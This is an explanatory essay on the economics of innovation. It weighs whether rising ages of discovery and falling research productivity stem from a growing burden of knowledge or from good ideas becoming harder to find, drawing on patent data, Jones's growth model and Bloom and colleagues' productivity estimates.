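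Under the random-impact rule, each of a scientist's papers has the same chance of being their best, so the age at which they do their best work depends on when they write their papers. Someone who publishes 30 papers before the age of 40 and 10 afterwards has a 75% chance of publishing the best one before 40, compared with 25% for someone with the opposite pattern. In the study by Sinatra and colleagues, the yearly output of the most successful scientists grew almost threefold over their careers. If senior scientists now publish a larger share of their work after 50 than their predecessors did, perhaps because they run bigger laboratories, their best papers would come later even if discovery had not become harder.

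Jones's measure of innovation potential doesn't separate these possibilities, since a 25-year-old can have low potential by writing few papers or by writing unimportant ones. The rule can't explain a late start either, because it concerns the order of a scientist's papers, not the scientist's age, and applies equally to people who first publish at 23 and at 31. It does weaken the idea that a late start wastes uniquely creative years. A scientist who starts eight years later loses the papers those years would have produced, but on this evidence those papers would have been no more likely to be great than later ones.

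*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found an exception. It followed university faculty through the 11 years around the year they received tenure, a permanent post. Their most cited papers came at random times in every comparison group, but not in the group aligned by year of tenure. Career rules can apparently affect when people do their most influential work, and an average over whole careers can hide this effect.

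### Credit within large teams

Committees also decide whose age represents a discovery. *How (Not) to Win a Nobel Prize in Physics*, from the American Institute of Physics, gives the example of gravitational waves. More than 1,000 people signed the paper that announced their detection, and three shared the 2017 prize. Most cases are less extreme, but the problem arises in any laboratory with a head and several junior researchers. If the head is 55 and four colleagues are 30, the team's average age is 35. If a committee honours only the head, the recorded achievement age is 55. As teams grow, honouring only their heads would raise the recorded age even if the researchers doing the experiments were as young as before. Jones's population model can't correct for this effect, because it treats the named winner as the person who made the advance.

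Some evidence suggests that prize committees don't usually favour laboratory heads over the people who did the research. Li and colleagues found that laureates were first author on 45% of their jointly written prize-winning papers, against 31% of their other joint papers, and were no more likely than usual to be last author. In many laboratory sciences, the first author does most of the hands-on work and the last author runs the group, so the prizes seem to reward doing the research more than seniority. But the data cover more than a century of prizes, so a recent shift towards laboratory heads might not show in the totals.

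### How far the inventors answer these doubts

Jones's second group, the inventors from the technology almanacs, avoids several of these problems. The compilers could name the dead and weren't limited to three winners, and inventors could be listed without waiting for a prize. Delays in recognition therefore can't explain the rise in age among inventors. When Jones modeled the groups separately, the start of the active career moved later by 8.9 years per century for 127 American inventors and by 10.3 years for 181 American laureates. He takes the similarity as a sign that the same forces affected both groups.

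The agreement is encouraging, but the inventors' estimate has a margin of about ten years either way, so on its own it is compatible with no change. Jones separately argues that neither longer lives nor a preference for lifetime achievement explains the rise in laureates' ages, because either should have produced more innovation at older ages, and the model found the change among the young. That argument doesn't rule out unfinished waiting. If young discoverers of recent decades are still missing from the list of laureates, the gap will appear in the model as a later start to the career. Ruling this out depends largely on the data on inventors, which cover too few people to do it firmly.

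The almanac data on inventors don't help resolve who gets credit in teams, because almanacs typically name one person as responsible for an advance, and that person may have run the laboratory. These inventors are also as unusual a group as the laureates. Jones's study of patents from 1975 to 2000 is more useful on both points because it covered ordinary inventors and did not require anyone to pick out outstanding people. Inventors' age at first patent rose at a rate of six years a century, or about a year and a half over the period.

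## The view that each generation has more to learn

If inventors now obtain their first patents later in life, it may be because they need more time to learn what earlier inventors worked out. This is the core of the burden of knowledge hypothesis. Jones (2009) starts by observing that people are born knowing nothing about any field and that the knowledge frontier moves as a field advances.

Experts can't hand over their expertise the way a factory owner can sell a machine or leave it to an heir, for whom it will work just as well. Each newcomer has to learn it, people learn at a limited rate, and what a person has mastered is lost when they die. Isaac Newton wrote in 1676 that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that anyone who wants to stand there must first climb the giants' backs, and that the climb gets harder as knowledge accumulates.

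People who respond by studying for longer have fewer years left for research, and those who specialise instead depend more on colleagues.

Jones illustrates this dependence with the microprocessor, using Michael Malone's history of the device. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Malone thought Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. The example shows why a specialist may need partners, but a single case can't show that inventors need them more often than they used to.

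### Six findings from patents

To find out how inventors in general had changed, Jones used a database of 2.1 million United States patents granted between 1975 and 1999. It lists each patent's inventors, its technological field and the earlier patents it cites. He tracked inventors across patents by name, and compared them over time and across fields that build on different amounts of earlier knowledge.

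| Measure | Change over time | Where patents build on more knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | Rose from 1.73 to 2.33 (1975–1999) | Larger teams |
| Age at first patent | Rose by 0.66 years a decade (1985–1999) | Almost no difference |
| Solo inventors' switching between fields | Fell by about 6% a decade (1975–1993) | Slightly less switching |

The growth in team size is the most solid of these findings. The average team grew by 35%, and teams grew in all 36 technological fields Jones examined, so the trend can't be only the result of patenting shifting towards fields with large teams, such as drug development. Teams behind US patents grew by about 17% a decade, roughly twice as fast as those behind foreign patents.

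However, teams grew much more slowly among independent inventors. The number of inventors per patent rose by about 0.39 a decade on patents owned by American companies, universities and similar organisations, but by only 0.05 on patents the inventors still owned. Yet field switching fell faster than average among these independent inventors. If narrower expertise were the main reason for larger teams, they should have needed more partners, but their teams hardly grew. They may lack the money to form teams, or choose inventions simple enough for one person. Either way, team size seems to depend on how inventors work as well as on how much they know.

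### The evidence on age and field switching

The evidence on age is more limited. Patents don't list birth dates, so Jones looked them up on a public website using inventors' names and postcodes. The search found a unique match for 56,281 people, or 7.5% of inventors with an American address.

The inventors in the sample were not a random selection, because inventors gave postcodes almost only on patents whose rights they had not yet transferred to an employer. Nearly everyone in the sample had therefore worked independently at least once. But American companies and other organisations owned about two-thirds of their other patents, compared with 73% of American patents generally, so they weren't all hobbyists. Adjusting for ownership and team size also barely changed the age trend.

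The database names inventors only from 1975 onwards, so a 50-year-old who first appears in it in 1980 might have been patenting since the 1950s. To avoid mistaking later patents for first ones, Jones counted only the 6,541 people who first appeared in 1985 or later, aged 25 to 35. Their average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade (with a 95% margin of about 0.2), or a little under a year over the whole period. He found no rise among people who first appeared after the age of 35.

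Changes in the age makeup of the population explain part of the trend among laureates and could explain part of this one too. American births rose during most of the 1950s and were much lower by the early 1970s, so Americans aged 25 to 35 were older on average in 1999 than in 1985. This alone would have raised the average age of new inventors. Jones reports adjusting for field, ownership and team size, but not for the number of people of each age.

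Age at first patent is also only an indirect measure of time spent studying, because it includes the time it takes to make a first invention. Jones thinks the error is small, since the gaps between an inventor's later patents are short and show no trend. But someone with a laboratory and a patent may invent faster than a beginner who is still looking for a job, so the gaps between later patents could be a poor guide to how long the first one takes.

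To study specialisation, Jones looked only at people who patented alone, since working with varied partners can make a narrow inventor look broad.

He also had to correct for the cutoff in his data. Someone who patented in 1976 had more than 20 years to patent again before the data ended, while someone who patented in 1997 had only two. Inventors are more likely to change fields when the gap between their patents is longer, so without a correction, the shorter gaps near the end of the data would have looked like growing specialisation.

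Jones therefore counted only pairs of patents filed within three years of each other and granted within three years of filing. In about 53% of these pairs, the two patents fell into different classes among the patent office's 414. This share fell by about three percentage points a decade, which gives the figure of 6%. Without the three-year limits, the unadjusted fall was about 9%.

Using broader fields made little difference. With 36 fields, or even six, switching still fell by 6% to 8% a decade. The result is good evidence about people who patent alone and often, but inventors who work in teams may have narrowed by a different amount.

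### Deep and shallow fields

If accumulated knowledge makes people specialise, inventors should specialise more in fields where more knowledge has accumulated. To measure how much knowledge lies behind a patent, Jones counted the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on as far back as the data allowed. He compared the size of this citation tree with those of other patents from the same year, using logarithms so that a few very large trees would not dominate the results.

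Patents with larger trees had more inventors. Jones estimated that a patent with a tree one standard deviation above the average had about 0.15 more inventors than an average patent, and one with a tree two standard deviations above had about 0.4 more. Among patents with smaller trees than average, team size varied little. He found that large teams tend to cite fewer patents, so the relationship can't be explained by large teams citing more. Average team size also differs widely between fields, from 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs.

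Solo inventors with larger trees behind their patents were less likely to switch fields, but the difference was small. An increase of one standard deviation in tree size was associated with a drop of about 0.7 percentage points in the chance of switching, or 1.8 points in the later data. In the 2005 version of his paper, Jones put less weight on this result. Because the data lack older citations, a large tree may show that a field has recently been productive, and inventors have little reason to leave a field with plenty of ideas.

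Age at first patent was almost the same across fields. Among people who first patented between 23 and 33, Jones reports an average age of 29 in 31 of the 36 fields, including fields as different as nuclear technology and furniture. A citation tree one standard deviation larger was associated with a first patent at most 0.1 years later. This was surprising, because one would expect people to study longer in fields with more to learn.

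The way he measured age may explain some of this uniformity. If a study includes only people aged 23 to 33, every field's average must fall in that range. It will probably be near the middle even if inventors typically start at 35 in one field and at 45 in another. Many inventors do start after 33. Brandeis University's *The Age of Invention* describes later research in which 22% of people filing for their first patent were over 50.

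The narrow age range limits how far the average can move over time, so the trend of 0.66 years a decade may understate how much later people were starting. The evidence that people started increasingly late is therefore stronger than the evidence that they started equally late in every field.

### How people choose what to learn

Jones built a model to explain why people in very different fields might study for the same length of time, while each generation studied for longer than the last. The model contains several areas of application, such as aircraft and drugs, each with its own body of knowledge. Designing an aircraft draws on fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. Jones pictures the knowledge behind each area as a circle with a circumference of 1, on which each point is a different subject.

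People who decide to become inventors choose an area, a point on its circle and the length of the arc that they will master from there. The length of the arc, *b*, is their breadth of expertise. The depth of the area, *D*, is how much they must learn about each subject to reach the knowledge frontier. They learn *b* × *D* in total, at a cost of

(*b* × *D*)^*e*

where *e* is a number that sets how fast the cost rises as people learn more. If *e* is 1, learning twice as much costs twice as much, and if *e* is 2 it costs four times as much.

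Carrying out an idea requires knowledge of the whole circle, so inventors need enough partners to cover it. An inventor who has mastered 40% of the circle works in a team of three, because two such inventors would cover only 80%.

Breadth also helps people to have ideas in the first place, since they have more facts and methods to combine. In the model, the rate at which an inventor has new ideas is proportional to

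*X*^*c* × *L*^(−*s*) × *b*^*k*

Here *X* is the level of technology in the economy and *L* is the number of inventors with the same speciality. The number *c* is the effect of existing technology on new ideas, which is positive if past advances make new ones easier and negative if people have already found the easy ones. The number *s* measures how much inventors duplicate each other's work when a speciality gets crowded, and *k* is the value of breadth. If *k* is 0.5, doubling a person's breadth gives them about 41% more ideas.

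Broader expertise therefore raises an inventor's earnings but also costs more to acquire, so people broaden their expertise until learning a little more would cost more than it would earn them. With these formulas, they spend the fraction *k*/*e* of their lifetime earnings from ideas on education, whichever area they enter. If *k* is 0.5 and *e* is 1, they spend half.

People can also choose a different area, or an ordinary job that requires no training. Suppose the knowledge behind drugs is three times as deep as the knowledge behind toys. Developing drugs looks less attractive at first, so fewer people choose it. Those who do face less competition for the same ideas, so they earn more. People stop avoiding the field once drug developers are as well off as toy designers after paying for their education. Since both groups spend the same share of their earnings on education, they must then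 also be buying the same amount of it.

Where knowledge is deeper, people specialise more instead of studying longer. If everyone learns 0.6 units of knowledge, a toy designer who faces a depth of 1 masters 60% of the circle and needs one partner. A drug developer who faces a depth of 3 masters 20% and works in a team of five. This matches the patent data, in which inventors in deeper fields are more specialised and work in larger teams, but are of similar age at their first patent.

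In the main model, education is an expense that people pay at the start of life, but Jones also worked out a version in which education takes time. In that version, too, people in every area study for the same length of time, and each generation studies for longer than the one before.

These results depend on strong assumptions. People in the model know what they would earn in each area, can enter any of them, and learn everything before they start work. Real inventors seem to keep learning. Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman (2021), in *Invention and the Life Course*, found ages for about 1.5 million American inventors and followed them through their careers. As solo inventors got older, their patents cited more prior patents, from a wider range of technological fields. So a person who starts out narrow may become broader later, which the model doesn't allow.

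### From education to economic growth

The same choices determine how breadth changes over time. Suppose the economy grows steadily, with technology and incomes both rising at a rate *g*. Inventors spend a constant share of their earnings on education, so their education spending also grows at *g*. Each generation therefore learns more than the last even if the frontier does not move, because incomes and the market for inventions have grown and education pays better. In this model, longer study alone is not evidence of a growing burden.

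Because learning costs (*b* × *D*)^*e*, spending that grows at *g* allows the amount people learn to grow at *g*/*e*. Depth, meanwhile, grows at *d* × *g*, where *d* is how fast depth grows with technology. A *d* of 2 means that a 1% improvement in technology adds 2% to what people must learn about each subject. Breadth is the amount people learn divided by depth, so it changes at the rate

*g*/*e* − *dg* = −(*d* − 1/*e*)*g*

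Inventors become narrower only if *d* is greater than 1/*e*, in other words if depth grows faster than the amount people learn.

To find the growth rate, Jones adds up what all inventors contribute. Each idea raises the level of technology by a fixed amount, so for technology to keep growing at *g*, the number of new ideas per year must also grow at *g*. The number of inventors grows at the same rate as the population, *n*. The number of ideas each inventor has changes for three reasons: better technology adds *cg*, duplication subtracts *sn*, and changing breadth subtracts *k*(*d* − 1/*e*)*g*. Together these give

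*g* = *n* + *cg* − *sn* − *k*(*d* − 1/*e*)*g*

and moving every term that contains *g* to the left and dividing gives

*g* = (1 − *s*)*n* / (1 − *c* + *k*(*d* − 1/*e*))

The following values are chosen only to show how the formula works.

| Letter | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Population growth | 1% a year |
| *s* | Duplication of effort | 0.25 |
| *c* | Effect of existing technology on new ideas | 0 |
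| *k* | Value of breadth | 0.5 |
| *d* | How fast depth grows with technology | 2 |
| *e* | How fast the cost of learning rises with the amount learned | 1 |

The top of the fraction is 0.75 × 1% = 0.75%, and the bottom is 1 + 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 1.5, so technology grows by 0.5% a year. Breadth shrinks at the same rate, so inventors a century later would master about 39% less of their field. If *d* were 1 instead of 2, people could keep up with the growing depth and breadth would stay constant. Growth would then be 0.75% a year, so with these numbers the burden of knowledge reduces growth by a third.

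Growth also depends on the population. In this model, only a growing number of inventors can sustain a constant rate of growth, so if *n* is zero, *g* is also zero.

### Why growth data can't identify the cause

In the formula, *c* represents fishing out. If *c* is −0.5, the bottom of the fraction rises by 0.5, as it does when *d* rises from 1 to 2.

| Case | *c* | *d* | Growth per year | Change in breadth per year |
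|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 0 | 1 | 0.75% | None |
| Burden of knowledge | 0 | 2 | 0.5% | −0.5% |
| Fishing out | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5% | None |
| Both | −0.5 | 2 | 0.375% | −0.375% |

An economist who knew only that growth was 0.5% a year couldn't tell whether people had more to learn or had used up the easier ideas. Counting researchers wouldn't help, because in every row their number rises by 1% a year while growth stays constant, so growth per researcher falls by about 1% a year.

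Research productivity, measured as percentage growth per researcher, falls even in the row with no obstacle. Each idea adds a fixed amount to technology, which is a smaller percentage when technology is more advanced, so constant percentage growth takes more and more ideas. Falling research productivity by this measure is therefore not enough to show that either obstacle exists.

Breadth is more informative because, in the model, fishing out slows growth but doesn't narrow people's expertise if they could otherwise keep up with the growing depth of knowledge. Evidence that inventors have narrowed therefore favours the burden of knowledge, though it doesn't rule out fishing out. Jones accepts that the burden could be the real cause of slowdowns that economists have attributed to fishing out, or a further obstacle alongside it. In the 2005 version, he left future researchers to devise a precise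 test for fishing out based on individual inventors.

It is hard to attribute a slowdown to one cause, as the fall in patents per research worker illustrates. In the same version, Jones noted that patents per American research worker had fallen by about half since 1975, and suggested that larger teams could roughly account for this. But if teams are 35% larger and work at the same pace, patents per inventor fall by only about a quarter. The fall would be somewhat larger for American inventors, whose teams grew faster, but larger teams probably explain only part of the decline.

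The formula is also limited as a description of the twentieth century because it assumes that researchers remain a constant share of the population, whereas research employment in the leading economies rose dramatically. It is more useful for showing how the causes combine than for estimating the size of each.

### Combining longer study with narrower expertise

The strongest part of the case that each generation has more to learn is that people are studying for longer and still becoming narrower. Jones argues that this combination is difficult to explain otherwise. People might study for longer because education pays better, but then they should become broader. If they chose to become narrower while the amount to learn stayed the same, they should need less study.

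Depth is defined as the amount a person learns divided by their breadth. If people learn 10% more than their predecessors but cover a part of the field that is 10% smaller, their depth is about 22% greater (1.10/0.90 ≈ 1.22).

This inference, however, assumes that people who patent later have learned more. Someone who finishes learning at 27 and then waits three years for a research job will get a first patent at about the same age as someone who studies until 30. Laureates also finished their doctorates later as the century went on, but longer doctorates could reflect slower careers as well as more to learn.

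The essay *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, mentions that badly designed scientific institutions might be wasting the extra resources they receive. If such institutions also made researchers wait longer for independence and rewarded them for staying with one topic, they would start later and switch fields less even if they had no more to learn than earlier generations. The patent trends appear in most technological fields, which makes a cause confined to particular fields unlikely, but a change affecting research careers generally could still produce them.

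One way to test this view without relying on people's ages is to study a field in which the frontier moved suddenly. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016) studies mathematics after the fall of the Iron Curtain, which brought a large body of unfamiliar Soviet work to western researchers. Research teams grew most in the subfields in which Soviet mathematicians had been strongest, both inside and outside the United States. An earlier version, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), reports that researchers in these subfields also increased their citations of Soviet work by more than others did. This is better evidence that new knowledge makes people collaborate than a general trend towards larger teams would be, because other causes of larger teams should have affected all subfields more equally.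 But it concerns a sudden influx of knowledge, and doesn't show that gradual accumulation explains most of the growth in teams.

Even if inventors have become narrower, the effect on growth depends on how much breadth helps them. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, by Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, describes a dispute over whether generalists or specialists are more creative. Some researchers think generalists have the advantage because they can combine a wider set of ideas, while others emphasise the benefits of specialising. If breadth contributed little, *k* would be close to zero, and narrowing would barely affect growth in the formula. In the example with a *d* of 2, reducing *k* from 0.5 to 0.1 raises growth from 0.5% to about 0.68% a year.

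Depth does not have to keep growing, either. Some critics of the hypothesis point out that a new theory can replace an old one, which students then no longer have to learn. Astronomers, for instance, no longer need to master the complicated systems that had the planets orbiting the Earth. Jones agrees that a scientific revolution could simplify a field and reduce the burden, and adds that better teaching could help people reach the frontier faster. If *d* fell to 0.5 in the original example, inventors would become broader with each generation and growth would rise to 1% a year.

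## The view that good ideas have become costlier to find

According to the fishing-out hypothesis, scientists made the easier discoveries first, so the remaining ones take more time, money or luck, however well trained the scientists are. On this view, simplifying a field so that students reach its frontier sooner would not necessarily make the next discovery easier.

A random search shows why good ideas might become harder to find. Suppose engineers test alloys at random and keep a record of the strongest so far. The tenth alloy has a one-in-ten chance of beating all the earlier ones, and the hundredth has a one-in-a-hundred chance. Between the 100th test and the 200th, the engineers can expect about 0.7 improvements, and they need another 200 tests to expect 0.7 more. The record keeps getting harder to beat even though the engineers are no worse at testing and have nothing extra to learn.

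In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the hypothesis and trace it to a conflict between growth theory and history. In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which a constant number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. He saw no evidence that research opportunities were running out. But in 1995 the economist Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones) pointed out that the United States had greatly increased its research effort without growing any faster.

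Charles Jones, Samuel Kortum (1997) and Paul Segerstrom (1998) each built models in which growth becomes harder to sustain as technology advances. According to Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), each successive invention in Segerstrom's model improves a product by the same percentage but takes more effort than the last.

### The idea equation

One equation captures the central claim of these models:

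growth rate of *A* = *a* × *S*^λ × *A*^(−θ)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort (for example, the number of researchers), and *a* is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ determines how much the growth rate rises when more research is done at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number raises the growth rate by only about 68%, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

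The exponent θ measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If θ is 0, as Romer assumed, a given number of researchers produces the same percentage growth in technology however advanced it already is. If θ is 1, they produce half the percentage growth once technology has doubled.

Suppose λ is 1 and 100 researchers initially improve technology by 2% a year, a rate that doubles its level in about 35 years. The table shows how many researchers are needed to keep growth at 2%.

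| Level of technology | θ = 0 | θ = 0.2 | θ = 1 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 115 | 200 | 800 |
| 4 | 100 | 132 | 400 | 6,400 |

Growth can therefore stay constant while research productivity falls. When θ is 1, growth in the example remains at 2%, but growth per researcher halves every time technology doubles. To keep growth at *g*, research effort has to grow at θ*g*/λ. If λ is 1, growth of 2% a year requires 2% more researchers each year when θ is 1, and 6% more when θ is 3.

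If the number of researchers stayed at 100 and θ were 1, technology would rise by 0.02 every year, which would be a shrinking percentage of its level. It would take 50 years to double instead of 35, and growth would by then have fallen to 1%. When θ is between 0 and 1, a given percentage improvement gets harder as technology advances, but an improvement of a fixed size gets easier. When θ is above 1, both get harder.

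A positive θ does not by itself prove fishing out, because an estimate based on growth and effort also includes any slowdown caused by narrower expertise.

### Falling research productivity, case by case

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), by Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists, is the best-known attempt to measure the decline in research productivity. The *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2020. The economists divided the growth rate of some measure of progress by the "effective number of researchers", which is research spending divided by the average earnings of male graduates. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year when male graduates earn $100,000 on average counts as 100 researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment.

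For the whole American economy, they measured progress by total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth declined somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year, mostly because effort rose. At this rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to maintain the same growth.

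National totals could be misleading, though. If an economy goes from 10 products with 10 researchers each to 100 products with 10 researchers each, total effort rises tenfold but every product improves as fast as before. Research productivity calculated from the totals would appear to collapse, although improving any one product had become no harder. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at individual products, diseases and firms. The ranges in the table reflect different measures of effort or, for firms, of progress. The θ values assume that λ is 1.

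| Case | Period | Fall in research productivity per year | Implied θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | About 5% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 4.8% to 7.6% | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 6.2% to 9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 4.4% to 7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 3.3% to 6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | From a 1.3% rise to a 3.4% fall | −0.9 to 2.5 |
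| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | Not estimated |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | 0.6% to 5.1% | Not estimated |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 3.7% to 7.2% | Not estimated |
| Listed US firms | Three decades | 4.5% to 14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 |

For chips, they used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which they treated as steady growth of 35% a year. They added up research spending by 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers and found that effort had risen 18-fold since 1971, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18. Other ways of dividing up the spending of large conglomerates gave factors between 8 and 26. Using Intel alone would have given 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

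Crop yields per acre roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on corn seed grew 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, but yields grew more slowly at the end of the period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 52. When Bloom and colleagues also counted research on protecting crops from threats such as pests, research productivity fell by a factor of 12 for corn and rose for cotton.

In medicine, the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend while research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but it then partly recovered, and by 2014 the overall fall was a factor of 5. Counting approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one, so the researchers also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates from particular diseases. For each disease, they multiplied its share of deaths by the years lost per death and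 by the percentage fall in its death rate.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured medical research effort by counting published papers, because spending was hard to divide by disease. In 1985 each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 to just over one. When all cancer papers were counted, research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006. The size of the decline therefore depends heavily on which count better represents research effort. Rising standards of evidence may have led doctors to run and publish more trials, which would exaggerate the growth in effort.

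Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and then less productive. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. Researchers could still use up the easiest ideas under that pattern, but only after they had learned how to exploit a new area.

Their data on listed companies cover far more of the economy, but the measures are cruder. They treated growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker as a sign of new ideas. Among 469 firms followed over three decades, research productivity measured by sales growth fell by a factor of 9, and it rose in only about 12% of them. But companies often grow fastest when they are young, so the decline may partly reflect the firms' ageing.

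Nintil, a blog about science and technology, cites a 2020 study by Böing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States and found a similar decline.

### Why chips have a low θ

Chips have one of the steeper declines in research productivity in the table but nearly the lowest θ. Bloom and colleagues estimate θ by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology improves. For chips, this is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the whole economy, it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, or more than 3.

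Research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies expanded research so fast, probably to meet soaring demand for computing. They used up the easier ideas quickly, but each doubling of chip density made the next only slightly harder. Research productivity can therefore fall steeply when researchers rush into a promising field, as well as when a field is nearly exhausted.

### Is percentage growth the right standard?

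The think tank Equitable Growth, in *Should-Read*, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark for whether ideas are getting harder to find. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal for computer chips. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they rose about three-million-fold. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so each effective researcher in 2014 would have added more than 150,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as one in 1971.

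Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They chose the percentage standard to test growth models that assume constant research productivity. As Clancy notes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, readers have mostly taken the paper as evidence of the broader fact that technological improvements keep requiring more research.

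Charles Jones points out that, for the economy as a whole, a θ of about 3 means that even productivity gains of a fixed absolute size have become harder to achieve. Each approved drug also took more research effort in 2014 than in 1970, a comparison that doesn't depend on percentages. For chips, though, ideas have become harder to find only if progress is measured in percentage gains.

### Problems with measuring output and effort

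Progress on existing products may slow while inventors open up new areas, as they did with electric power after steam and semiconductors after the internal combustion engine. Studies of corn or chips would miss this. Bloom and colleagues reply that new products should show up in national productivity, and that research productivity measured at the national level also fell. They acknowledge one possible exception, that all the additional researchers might have gone into improving existing products while a constant number kept inventing new ones just as productively. They think this unlikely because no growth model they know of would produce that division of labour in a growing population.

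National statistics may also understate the value of new products, but the error would have to be enormous to account for the whole decline. If productivity growth had started at 1.5% a year and risen in proportion to the 23-fold increase in research effort, it would have reached almost 35% a year. Errors in measuring effort may be a greater concern. If inventors in the 1930s did much of their work outside recorded budgets, effort has grown less than measured.

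Dividing research spending by graduate earnings may overstate growth in the number of effective researchers. As more people go to university, the average graduate may become less able, which would hold down average earnings. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they divided by national income per person instead. Adjusting spending only for consumer prices would have made the decline in research productivity steeper, since wages have risen faster than prices over the long run.

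It is harder to determine how much researchers get in each other's way. When Bloom and colleagues set λ to 0.75 instead of 1, the estimated yearly decline in research productivity shrank from 5.3% to 4.1% for the whole economy and from 6.8% to 5.1% for chips. For cancer research measured by all papers, the small fall became a small rise. Researchers can infer only the ratio of θ to λ from steady growth. For example, sustaining 2% growth requires effort to grow by 6% a year whether λ is 1 and θ is 3 or λ is 0.5 and θ is 1.5. The difference matters because crowding would ease if fewer people did research at once, whereas using up the easier ideas is permanent.

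### Patents, productivity and how ideas spread

Even a well-measured decline in research productivity could have causes other than scarcer ideas. Bloom and colleagues mention that companies might do more research to defend their market position, or governments might spend too little on basic science. The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares research to pressing a car's accelerator. A driver who uses more fuel without accelerating faster may have reached the engine's limits, but could also be going uphill.

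Fort and colleagues looked for such causes by examining separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth, two steps that Bloom and colleagues had combined. They linked patents to Census Bureau records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. If ideas had become harder to find, firms should have obtained fewer patents for the same research spending. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell among publicly traded companies but rose among firms as a whole. Counts of patents weighted by citations, or limited to those classed as breakthroughs, rose in both groups.

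Fort and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% typically obtained about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, the figure was about 4.7%. They acknowledge that the spending may not have caused the extra patents, but if extra research had become less fruitful, one would expect the figure to have fallen.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms might patent smaller inventions than before, or the patent office might have become more lenient. Either change should have weakened the link between patents and growth. But Fort and colleagues found that firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker throughout the period, and that the link was strongest in the later years. They accept that the most important ideas for growth may be ones nobody patents, and that these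 could have become scarcer.

The findings of Fort and colleagues conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. Fort's team compared percentage growth in sales per worker with percentage growth in the stock of patents. A firm with 100 patents needs five new ones to increase its stock by 5%, while a firm with 200 needs ten. So each new patent can contribute less growth than before even if the link between the two percentages is steady. In their data, the growth predicted from firms' own patents stayed fairly steady while total research spending roughly tripled, so predicted growth per dollar of research must have fallen substantially, even though patents per dollar rose.

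Fort and colleagues also find that growth not associated with a firm's own patents was lower after about 2002. One explanation they offer is that firms now gain less from ideas developed elsewhere. If so, part of the slowdown comes from how ideas spread, and helping firms adopt them could raise growth without making discoveries easier. Changes in regulation or competition might also have slowed growth. Bloom and colleagues include all these effects in θ, so their estimate for the whole economy probably overstates how fast ideas themselves are getting harder to find.

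### What fishing out predicts about age

Fishing out alone doesn't predict that scientists will make great discoveries at older ages than before. If scarcer ideas halve the innovation potential of 30-year-olds and 50-year-olds alike, there are half as many discoveries, but each age group still makes the same share of them, so the average age of discovery doesn't change.

Achievement ages would rise if the remaining problems took longer to solve. Francis Halzen proposed detecting neutrinos in Antarctic ice 25 years before the discovery that his proposal led to. If more discoveries now require decades of construction and data collection, scientists who have their ideas young will still finish the work late in their careers. Harder problems could also require more preparation, which would raise achievement ages through longer training, as in the burden-of-knowledge explanation.

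Scarcer ideas could also delay an inventor's first patent, even if training stayed the same. Someone who has a patentable idea every two years on average will wait about two years for the first one, or about four if ideas come half as often. The rise in age at first patent that Benjamin Jones found might therefore partly reflect scarcer ideas. But a general shortage of ideas should also have lengthened the gaps between an inventor's later patents, and Jones found no trend in those gaps. This is evidence against the explanation, although inventors who ran out of ideas after one patent would have left no gap to measure.

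## Do scientists start later because there is more to learn, or because careers are slower?

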